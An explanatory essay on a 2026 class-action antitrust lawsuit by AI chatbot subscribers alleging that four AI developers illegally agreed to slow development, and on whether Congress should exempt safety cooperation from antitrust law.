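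In September 2026, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country.

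The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Altman had partly anticipated it in his reply to Amodei. He welcomed consistent federal requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

The companies have a good argument that four people who endorse an essay have not made an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. The subscribers would also have to prove that the slowdown happened and harmed them. ChatGPT users have already lost one antitrust claim against Microsoft, over OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computers, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

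If there was an agreement, though, good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that leaving safety to private agreements between the companies is dangerous, and many advocates of a strict regulator hold a similar view.

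Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Supporters of an exemption can argue that without one, a developer's lawyers may stop its engineers from warning a competitor. But companies can already cooperate a good deal without an exemption. Courts usually weigh a joint testing standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a 2004 law spares a standards body triple damages if it notifies the antitrust agencies and runs an open, balanced process. That law does not protect the companies that take part, and an agency's promise not to prosecute them would not stop subscribers from suing, so a full waiver would need an act of Congress.

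Congress could exempt developers from antitrust law when they warn each other about newly discovered dangers or work together on tests. Agreements on prices, release dates or the pace of development would stay open to challenge unless a public official had approved them. With this exemption, if a rival developer had found the same error about the two medicines a month earlier, its engineers could have passed on the warning without first asking a lawyer.
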